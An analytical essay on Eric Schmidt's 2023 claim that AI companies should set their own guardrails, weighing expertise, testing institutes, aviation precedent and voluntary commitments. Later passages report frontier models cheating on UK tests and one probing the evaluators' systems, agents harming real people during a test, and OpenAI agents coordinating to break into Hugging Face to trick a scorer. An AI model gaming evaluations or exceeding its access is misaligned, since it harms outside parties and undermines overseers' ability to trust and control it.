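# Eric Schmidt's May 2023 claim that AI companies, not government, should set AI guardrails

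## What Schmidt said, and how it fits Schmidt's other statements

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and later its chairman. In May 2023, in an interview on NBC's *Meet the Press*, he argued that the companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) should set the limits on the technology themselves, because nobody outside the industry could understand it well enough to do so. NBC posted a clip of the remark on 14 May, two days before Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to the US Senate about AI.

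Schmidt no longer ran a large AI company when he said this, but he had stayed close to the industry and the government. He had co-founded the venture Schmidt Futures, sat on the boards of public and private institutions and consulted for the US Department of Defense, according to Swyx Mixtape's *Eric Schmidt on AI*. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. Its final report, published in March 2021, recommended a "modest down payment" of $40 billion on developing AI, according to Fortune's (2023) coverage of the NBC interview. In a conversation with the Hoover Institution, Schmidt said that the country needed a plan "to win, or at least not lose", and that the commission wanted a technology competitiveness council under the vice president to coordinate work already under way across government. So he supported government involvement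 in funding AI and organising its development, but doubted that government should write the rules.

The question had become urgent in the months after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation. Schmidt told CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023) that ChatGPT had reached a hundred million users in about two months, while Google's Gmail had taken roughly five years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk supported a delay, while Bill Gates and Schmidt opposed one.

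Much of the argument that followed depended on the meaning of "guardrails", which are limits on what an AI system may do or on how a company may build and release it. Either the system's maker or the law can set these limits, and Schmidt has used the word for both kinds. On CNN he described guardrails that developers build into a model so that it refuses, for instance, to help someone hurt other people, and he complained that many open-source systems had none. He told NBC that countries would have to agree on guardrails. Self-regulation is narrower because companies write their own rules and enforce them, if at all, without a public authority. A self-regulating company can have strict guardrails, but nobody outside the company can compel it to keep them.

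### The interview with Meet the Press

Jacob Ward, an NBC correspondent, interviewed Schmidt for *Meet the Press Reports*, a companion series to the Sunday programme. The 14 May post paired the clip with one sentence from Schmidt: "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." Above the quotation, NBC's staff summarised his view as being that the companies developing AI "should be the ones to establish industry guardrails" and policy makers should not. The direct opposition between companies and policy makers is NBC's wording. Fortune also used its own wording in its headline the next day, in which Schmidt "tells government" to leave AI regulation to Big Tech.

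Most of the central phrases appear together in Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*, a short and hostile article. According to the article, Ward asked whether AI needed guardrails, given how readily it produces falsehoods. Schmidt answered that the problem would get much worse once the technology became more widely available, which he said would happen very quickly. He continued, "I would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries." He gave as his reason the sentence in NBC's post, which Futurism prints with "what is possible" instead of "what's possible". He added, "There's no one in the government who could get it right."

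In other parts of the conversation that Fortune quoted, Schmidt said he was concerned about "premature regulation, especially from the government", because it is "always written in a restrictive way". He preferred "an agreement among the key players" not to enter a "race to the bottom", meaning that each company cuts its safety effort because its rivals might. He said the key issue was how to put guardrails "on the worst behaviors" and how to reach international agreement on what those behaviours are.

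The proposal rests on the premises that outsiders lack the knowledge to set limits and that the companies can agree on limits among themselves and keep to them. The complaint about restrictive drafting is separate, since a legislature could understand AI fully and still write a law that Schmidt would find too restrictive. If that complaint was his main reason, better-informed officials would not have changed his mind. His wish for international agreement is also hard to reconcile with the rest, because governments ordinarily make such agreements. He may have meant an understanding among companies in several countries, but the quoted words do not make this clear.

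NBC returned to the interview four weeks later. The show notes for the Meet the Press special edition *June 11 — The A.I. Revolution* (2023) list a segment in which Ward asks Schmidt whether AI developers can be regulated.

No full transcript of the interview appears to be available. Schmidt may have gone on to say that government could build a regulatory structure around whatever the industry had worked out, which would make his position "industry first" rather than "industry instead of government". Neither NBC's post nor the accounts in Fortune and Futurism include such a statement, so it cannot be treated as part of the record. Some of the quoted wording supports the milder reading. Calling regulation "premature" implies that a time will come when it no longer is, and "the current companies" suggests a temporary arrangement. The sentence about non-industry people supports the stronger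 reading, since Schmidt put no time limit on it.

### Statements before May 2023

Schmidt had warned against early regulation of AI in 2018 and again in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. In 2021 he published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In an interview about the book, GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that government lacked people who could formulate a solution, though at that time he also wanted historians and social scientists to take part. He also complained that no one was debating how humans would coexist with this kind of intelligence.

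Schmidt addressed the subject repeatedly in the spring of 2023, and his remarks were not entirely consistent. Before the House Oversight Committee, he mocked a European rule requiring AI systems to be able to explain themselves when used for something critical. He said that current systems by definition could not do this, and that neither could a teenager. Futurism places this hearing in early May, but *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), which he submitted to a subcommittee of that committee, is dated 8 March. If the quotation comes from the same hearing, as seems likely, Schmidt made the joke before the pause letter appeared and about two months before the NBC clip.

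Also in March, he suggested in an interview with *Amanpour & Company* that an agreement between government and private players over AI regulation was critical, as Fortune (2023) reported on 3 April. Days later, his emphasis had changed. On 7 April, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the government's response "today" would be "clumsy" because there were "very few people in government who understand this stuff". He therefore favoured "letting the industry try to get its act together", which Fortune took to mean voluntary guidelines that businesses would write for themselves.

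This is a weaker form of the NBC argument. In April Schmidt said that very few people in government understood AI, and in May he said that no one outside the industry could. A government could fix the problem he described in April by hiring. Taken literally, the May claim means that no one could acquire the knowledge without joining the industry, including academics, civil society groups and independent engineers as well as officials. Schmidt was speaking off the cuff both times, so he may not have changed his mind, but the May claim needs more evidence because it is broader.

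Schmidt had a separate reason for rejecting the six-month pause. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in April that it would "simply benefit China", in remarks that Futurism reprinted. In the same remarks, he called for "getting everybody together ASAP" to discuss the appropriate guardrails. Futurism's writer concluded from the NBC clip that "everybody" had meant mainly industry players. That is a fair guess about Schmidt's position by May, but the March interview is evidence against his having meant this in April, because he had described an agreement that included government.

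### The CNN interview of 16 May 2023

Two days after NBC posted the clip, on the morning of Altman's testimony, Schmidt told the CNN presenter Julia Chatterley that "the government needs to be a bit more aggressive". The rest of the conversation shows that he was discussing a different subject from the one in his NBC remark, so the statement is not the reversal it appears to be.

Chatterley had invited Schmidt to discuss an article he had co-written for *The Atlantic* on how AI could amplify the worst features of social media. It proposed five reforms: platforms would authenticate every user, label AI-generated material, disclose more data and sometimes be liable for what they carry, and the age of "internet adulthood" would rise to 16 and be enforced. Schmidt worried that cheap tools now let anyone make convincing fake pictures and videos, and that platforms spread them because outrage holds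 attention, which brings in revenue. Just before the sentence about aggressiveness, he said that "a new Osama bin Laden" could flood the public with misinformation for as long as he liked. Just after it, he said that the United States should act in a way consistent with free speech, and that he wanted the free speech of humans, "not of robots".

So Schmidt was calling for the government to be more aggressive about AI-made content on social media and to press the platforms that distribute it. The sentence itself mentions neither AI nor social media. The conversation around it covered both, but in it Schmidt did not ask for rules on how OpenAI or Google should build or release a model. He mentioned developers only briefly, to praise OpenAI for testing GPT-4, then its newest model, against the worst uses, and to say that such systems "have to actually be checked". He did not say who should check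 them. Once systems could improve themselves, he said, there would be "a different regulatory set of problems", but the problems in the article had to come first.

Even for social media, Schmidt thought the platforms should first police false and manipulative images themselves, and that the government would have to regulate if they failed. He expected regulation, shame and advertisers to force the platforms to act, since advertisers do not want to appear next to misinformation. Chatterley doubted this, arguing that small and medium-sized businesses buy most of the advertising and need the platforms too much to leave. She thought Congress had to act. Schmidt did not answer her point about advertisers.

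Schmidt also admitted that, fifteen years earlier, people in technology had misunderstood human behaviour because they assumed that everyone would be as well behaved as "tech people". The companies knew their software very well but did not know how the public would use it, and industry insiders do not obviously know more about that than anyone else.

The CNN interview does not contradict the NBC claim, but it shows the claim's limits. Schmidt was willing to have government impose duties on technology companies in a field where he thought the harm was visible and the remedies were known. He thought neither condition yet held for AI models themselves.

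### Statements since

Later in May 2023, Schmidt warned that AI posed an existential risk and could kill a very large number of people. He did not reverse what he had told NBC by calling for a regulator. In October, he spoke about social media again, telling a Harvard audience how he would regulate it: "Label the users, label the content, hold people responsible" (Harvard Gazette, 2023). He called controlling the spread of open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, an unsolved problem and invited the students to work on it. That admission matters for his NBC proposal because an agreement among the key players would not bind anyone outside it.

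In November 2023 he spoke in favour of international bodies for AI, which made the international agreement he had mentioned to NBC somewhat more concrete. He remained wary of binding law. He called the European Union's AI Act too restrictive while it was still pending, The Record reported, and advised against regulating until there was "a more clear target". He did want the United States to appoint an AI "czar", a single official in charge of AI.

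Schmidt's tone changed most clearly in December 2024, when he told George Stephanopoulos of ABC, "Government has a role" (Fortune, 2024). He recalled the late Kissinger's view that the future of intelligence should not be left to people like Schmidt, and added, "The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions." That last sentence may be Kissinger's opinion or Schmidt's own, but Schmidt offered it in support of his own point.

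In the same interview, Schmidt discussed unplugging systems that begin recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses each gain in its own abilities to produce the next. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* gives his reasoning more fully. He imagines someone telling a computer to learn everything. The machine works through French, science and politics, learns about electricity, finds that it needs more of it, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply. Schmidt says that in such a case "we're going to unplug them all", and that most people in the industry who have thought about it expect a very serious regulatory response once self-improvement begins. On this one subject, he expects intervention from outside the companies and apparently welcomes it.

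Schmidt repeated his complaints about Europe most bluntly in a February 2025 Bloomberg interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on European AI regulation*. He says he spent ten years trying to persuade Europe to innovate instead of regulating. He calls the AI Act "essentially regulation not investment in the future" and concludes that Europe is unlikely to matter.

In July 2026 Schmidt signed a public letter that calls on policymakers to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards the benefit of humanity. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* that four economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, organised the letter, and that more than half of the 200-odd other signatories were also economists. The signatories want economists as well as technology experts to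 contribute to the rules. In May 2023 Schmidt had asked the companies to define the boundaries, whereas this letter asks policymakers to build guardrails with advice from people who mostly do not work in the industry. The letter is limited evidence of his position, though, because it is brief, focuses on economic upheaval such as job losses, and mentions no particular law in Deutscher's account. It could be signed both by a supporter of strict licensing and by someone who wanted government to do little more than endorse industry standards.

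Two later reports add less than their headlines suggest. In September, Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) quoted Schmidt's answer to a question about a future in which AI systems are too advanced for people to understand what they do: "Switch it off." He had said much the same in 2024, and the article may repeat an older interview, so it is poor evidence of a new position. In November he told Axios that "our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits", a remark about public relations. In TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*, Eric Hal Schwartz replied that Schmidt underestimates how much people already understand about AI from using it. As in 2023, Schmidt spoke as a member of the industry and attributed a disagreement with the public to what the public does not know.

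### What held steady and what moved

Schmidt's dislike of broad rules written in advance hardly changed from his warnings in 2018 and 2019, through the joke about teenagers, to the Bloomberg interview. It rests as much on his view of competition between countries as on his view of what officials know. In a talk that MIT Sloan reported, he said that every country should have a "how-do-we-win-AI" plan beside its plan for regulation. In the same talk, he was more open to intrusive rules for social media than his remark to NBC, that no one in government could get AI right, would suggest. He proposed a working group of 10 to 20 people to draw up a list of regulations, which might make some content illegal, require platforms to tell humans from bots and make companies publish their algorithms, though he doubted that their chief executives would agree on anything.

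Schmidt's view of who should decide changed over time. In May 2023 he said the current companies should, and his reason excluded everyone else. By December 2024 he was saying that technologists should not decide alone, and by July 2026 he was asking policymakers to build institutions. The change looks smaller if one starts from March 2023, when he wanted government and companies to reach an agreement together. The NBC interview in May then appears to be the furthest he swung towards the industry, at a time when ChatGPT was a few months old and many people were asking for a halt. His later statements also leave the companies a large role, since technologists would still help make the decisions.

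A defender of Schmidt can use this sequence to argue that his May 2023 remark was advice for that spring, which he withdrew as the technology and the government's knowledge of it developed. The words "premature" and "current" support that defence, but it is harder to reconcile with the reason he gave. If no one outside the industry can understand what is possible, bringing outsiders into the decision eighteen months later achieves little unless they can learn in the meantime, and in that case being outside the industry was never the obstacle.

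## Is it true that outsiders cannot understand AI well enough?

Schmidt argues that companies should set the guardrails because only the industry can set good limits. In his view, good limits require knowledge of what AI systems can do, and only people in the industry have that knowledge.

Most of the dispute is about whether only the industry has the knowledge to set limits on AI, which can mean three things. First, it may mean that governments employed too few experts in 2023. Second, it may mean that they could never acquire enough, because people learn how frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) work only by building them. Third, it may mean that even expert outsiders cannot examine the models and the companies' records. Governments can solve the first problem by hiring experts and the third by requiring access by law. Schmidt's conclusion therefore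 depends on the second meaning, that nobody outside the industry can acquire the expertise, which is also what his words to NBC literally mean. Even if that were true, it would show only that outsiders would set bad limits, not that the companies would set good ones.

### The case for Schmidt

The government was short of AI experts in 2023. According to Stanford University's 2023 AI Index Report, about 65 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2021, while fewer than 1 percent went into government. The United States had no public body dedicated to testing frontier models until it announced one in November 2023, six months after Schmidt's interview.

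The technology also changes quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, estimated in December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025). At that rate, if a rule took two years to write, AI systems could complete tasks eight times as long by the time it was finished. In 2026 the institute wrote that the length was doubling "every few months" and that the pace had increased. These figures help Schmidt's case for flexible rules, but the fact that a government body produced them counts against his claim that outsiders cannot understand AI well enough.

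Schmidt's case is stronger where it rests on information asymmetry, meaning that the regulated company knows much more about its product than the regulator does. An AI company knows what data it used to train a model, which dangerous abilities appeared in its tests, which fixes failed and what it plans to release next. Outsiders usually see only the finished product, and may not know that the company has a more capable model. A regulator would not remove this advantage by hiring experts. But a company can hand over test results and let outsiders examine a model, so the asymmetry is at least as good an argument for compulsory disclosure as for self-regulation.

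### What technical knowledge does not settle

A company may know exactly how much a model helps an amateur break into computers without knowing how much extra hacking hospitals and banks should tolerate in return for a better coding assistant. The people who bear the risk have a claim to be heard on this, and the company is not neutral, because it earns money from releasing the model. Setting the "reasonable boundaries" that Schmidt wanted to leave to companies partly requires this kind of judgement. Schmidt's defenders can fairly reply that nobody can weigh a risk without understanding it, but experts can explain a risk to legislators without making the decision themselves.

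Schmidt had made much the same objection himself. In his interview with GZERO Media about *The Age of AI*, he recalled Kissinger's account of how physicists worked with historians, social scientists and economists to develop the theory of nuclear deterrence in the early 1950s, and said "we need the same initiative right now". If society left the matter to "computer scientists like me", he said, they would build efficient systems that might not reflect how people want to live. In that interview he treated the government's lack of expertise as a reason to bring more kinds of people into the discussion, but in 2023 he used a similar complaint to justify including fewer.

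The nuclear precedent shows that people who could not have built a technology can still contribute to its control. The comparison with AI is limited because governments owned the nuclear weapons and could give the strategists secret information, while private companies own the leading AI models.

Schmidt's admission on CNN that technologists had misjudged the public also suggests that insiders' understanding has limits. In the talk reported by MIT Sloan, he traced such mistakes to the similar backgrounds of the people who build the tools. Historians, doctors or police officers may well be better than engineers at foreseeing some uses of those tools.

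Developers do not fully understand their own models either. They train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they often have to test it to find out what it can do. Bremmer told Schmidt that AI specialists frequently answered "We don't know" when he asked why their methods gave the results they did. Schmidt agreed that the technology was "not precise" and that new behaviour emerged when developers combined its parts. Five years later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) states that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore comes from experiments on a finished model, and a competent outsider can also run them if the company provides the model.

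### How aviation regulators handle the same problem

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners even though their manufacturers know more about them than it does. The agency sets the requirements. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about once per billion flight hours. The manufacturer must then show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that its design complies, and the FAA's engineers and test pilots check the evidence. The manufacturer has a strong reason to share what it knows, because it cannot sell the aircraft until the FAA is satisfied.

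This arrangement depends on honest manufacturers and on an agency with enough staff to check their work. It failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA lets selected company employees approve much of the certification work on its behalf, and at Boeing an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of them. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and made it much more powerful during development. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

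A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not been adequately aware of what MCAS did. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

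FAA engineers would have understood the missing facts if Boeing had supplied them, and outside experts worked out what had gone wrong within months. Schmidt could point out that even a regulator with decades of experience had to rely on the company. But Boeing, which knew the most, had approved a dangerous design. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and by giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

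Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI because it has a century of accident records and established ways to calculate how often a part will fail, whereas nobody can calculate a frontier model's rate of catastrophic failure per hour of use. An AI regulator could demand evidence from companies, but it would have fewer settled tests to ask for, so early rules would probably be crude. That does not show that the companies should write them alone. Congress introduced federal certification of aircraft with a 1926 law, before aviation had mature methods for assessing safety.

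### Government testing institutes since 2023

Britain set up its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It has tested frontier systems since then, and its first public overview of the results, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists more than 40 contributors, including Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the government. A government can evidently hire people with the necessary knowledge, although Schmidt might answer that Irving gained his in the industry. Such hiring also carries the risk that officials will share the outlook of their former employers.

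In 2026 the institute examined whether frontier models cheat in its tests, and all the models it tested did (The Next Web, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). When testers asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. One model, given a task that the institute had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert.

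In December 2026 the institute added that several properties people rely on to monitor AI systems were weakening, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected. Civil servants produced these findings about how the newest models behave, some of them from tests before release. The findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that no non-industry person can understand what is possible.

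The institute has also had a serious failure. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. It paused the riskiest of these tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident shows that expert outsiders can lose control of a model, but AI companies had similar incidents in the same period, so it gives no reason to trust companies' testing more than a government's.

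The AI Security Institute lacks power over the companies, which can ignore its advice if they disagree. It tests their models under voluntary promises of access. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing experience to suggest what developers should do, but states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The United States did something similar with far less money. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading companies agreed to do so in May 2026. The think tank calls the government's evaluations "rigorous", even though it opposes new regulatory powers and fears that such powers would become a political tool. Its position is more defensible than Schmidt's, because one can doubt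 that government should decide which models companies release and still accept that its staff can understand them.

The American body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired and dismissed one director within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its officials now report informally to the White House, and in October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there.

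Schmidt's April 2023 complaint that very few people in government understood AI may therefore still be fair in Washington. But the British institute had the same three years to learn about the same technology. The gap between them comes from funding, pay and political choices, all of which a government can change. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the American center more money and support, which suggests the company thinks officials can learn the subject.

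### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

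The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and refined the company's explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

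The investigators had much less access than they were competent to use. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the security breach extended or whether the company's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

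OpenAI did invite the team back twice and supply more data when the first set was incomplete. Some readers still found the terms unacceptable. One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong, asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. The comparison is apt because crash investigators do not need an airline's invitation, and the airline cannot edit their report.

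The length of the records caused a difficulty unrelated to access. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and it made errors that they did not notice for some time. OpenAI's employees cannot read millions of words unaided either. As AI systems produce more than any person can check, working at the company that built them becomes less of an advantage.

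### US access to models before release

The US government obtained broader access to AI models in 2026 by using its power over the companies. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the order classifies the tests of models' advanced hacking abilities and does not require the government to publish the framework. The National Security Agency has a central role, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One (2026).

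The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement, a rule that companies need government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which did not return until July. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of the administration, but the events support its view that companies now have good reason to comply.

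There is therefore little doubt now that the government can gain access. How well it uses that access is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot inspect its methods. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A columnist at Semafor contrasts the secrecy with the way governments approve medicines and test cars, but suspects that officials do not yet have much of a method to hide. If so, the government has secured access before it has the expertise to make full use of it, the reverse of the British institute's position.

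The secrecy could also affect testers abroad. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access to American models even if its staff understand them well.

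## Could the companies agree on limits among themselves?

Even if the companies understood AI better than anyone else, Schmidt's plan would fail unless they could agree on limits and keep to them. He wanted the "key players" to agree not to enter a race to the bottom. Such a race can start even when every company would prefer to be careful, because each fears that a rival will test less and release its product sooner.

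To prevent this, the companies need a shared limit precise enough for everyone to tell when a company has broken it. "Test responsibly" is too vague, but "give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release" is precise enough. They also need a way to detect breaches, most of which would happen inside a company, out of rivals' sight. The penalty for a breach has to outweigh the gain. The agreement also has to cover newcomers and foreign companies, or the careful companies will lose customers to firms that never agreed to the limit.

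Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, doubted that a pause could meet two of these conditions. In a May 2023 interview that CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2023) replayed that July, he said people in China would carry on if people in America stopped. He added, "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it."

### A worked example with two companies

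Suppose two companies are about to release competing models. Each must decide whether to test fully or skip testing, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each company does.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by skipping, and the same is true of B. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not change these payoffs, so it gives neither company a reason to test.

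A penalty does change the payoffs. If a company loses *p* for skipping tests, it gets 4 − *p* when its rival tests and 2 − *p* when its rival skips. Testing still gets it 3 and 1, so testing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as long as *p* is above 1. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty for each breach they catch must be above 4.

Customers can punish a careless company by leaving it, so the penalty need not come from a regulator. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried to create a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In the example, that works if buyers reward testing by more than 1. Schmidt once described a real case of this kind, in which toxic videos were making TikTok less entertaining, so the company built an AI system to find and mute them. But those videos damaged TikTok's own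 product, whereas much of the harm from a badly tested AI model, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, falls on people who never bought it.

Companies also release models repeatedly, which gives them another reason to keep a promise. Suppose both companies test until either one skips, and both skip in every round after that. The company that skips first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1, but then gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 1 each time. If it gives each round *w* times the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*). This sum is at least 1 when *w* is one half or more. If that holds for both companies, neither gains by skipping, and they can keep testing without a regulator.

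This depends on each company seeing what the other does. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, the company that skips testing gains twice before its rival responds, and the weight it must give later rounds for the agreement to hold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. If the breach stays hidden for good, no weight is high enough. A company that expects the next model to decide the competition will also give later rounds little weight. Even patient companies may both skip testing, since neither gains by being the only one to test.

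### Schmidt's own doubt, and antitrust law

Schmidt had questioned whether companies could make such an agreement less than a year before he proposed one to NBC. At an MIT conference in 2022, he imagined that a small working group had drawn up a list of rules for AI. He then asked how anyone would get chief executives who are, "independent of what they say, driven by revenue", to agree on anything, according to Walsh, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the challenges of regulating AI*. He had been a chief executive himself for more than 20 years. Promising not to race may be easier than accepting a list of rules, but in his quoted remarks to NBC, he didn't explain how to get chief executives to agree.

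Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to test for longer, their customers wait longer for new products, and a court might see the agreement as a way to restrict supply. Rivals can probably defend a common testing method more easily than a common release schedule.

This problem reached the courts in September 2026. Amodei's essay had argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that doing so would be harder than agreeing to it. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs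 built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The plaintiffs may well lose, since executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to anything. Still, the suit is awkward for the companies because the plaintiffs quote their open promises, which are the only ones the public can hold them to. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Congress and the courts decide how far rivals may coordinate, so the companies cannot set limits entirely among themselves.

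### The White House commitments of July 2023

Two months after Schmidt's interview, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the same eight voluntary commitments, though they made them to the government. The commitments were public and carried no legal penalty of their own. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave before release, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their models from theft, reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-made content and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

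The White House had pressed for the agreement. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told CNN that in just ten weeks the White House had "frankly pushed us together". That work began at about the time of Schmidt's interview, ten weeks before the announcement. Smith and Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, both described the agreement as a step toward law rather than a substitute for it. Smith called it "the first draft of what will be the laws of the future", and Reed called it a bridge to regulation.

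*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on whether the companies kept these promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

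The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. Companies tended to do well on promises that were also good for their business. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The average was 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to let a government institute test their models.

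A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and companies have a good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Other scores may be too high, because the researchers gave companies credit for a helpful step even if they also did something that worked against it, and some companies scored well on labelling AI-made audio and images because they made neither. The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have planned the same steps anyway.

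Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vaguely worded and had no mechanism for monitoring the companies. In the terms of the example, the companies had no precise limit and no reliable way to see a breach, and a company that broke a promise faced only some embarrassment.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, is the existing body that most resembles Schmidt's proposal. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports, partly to help its members keep their voluntary commitments.

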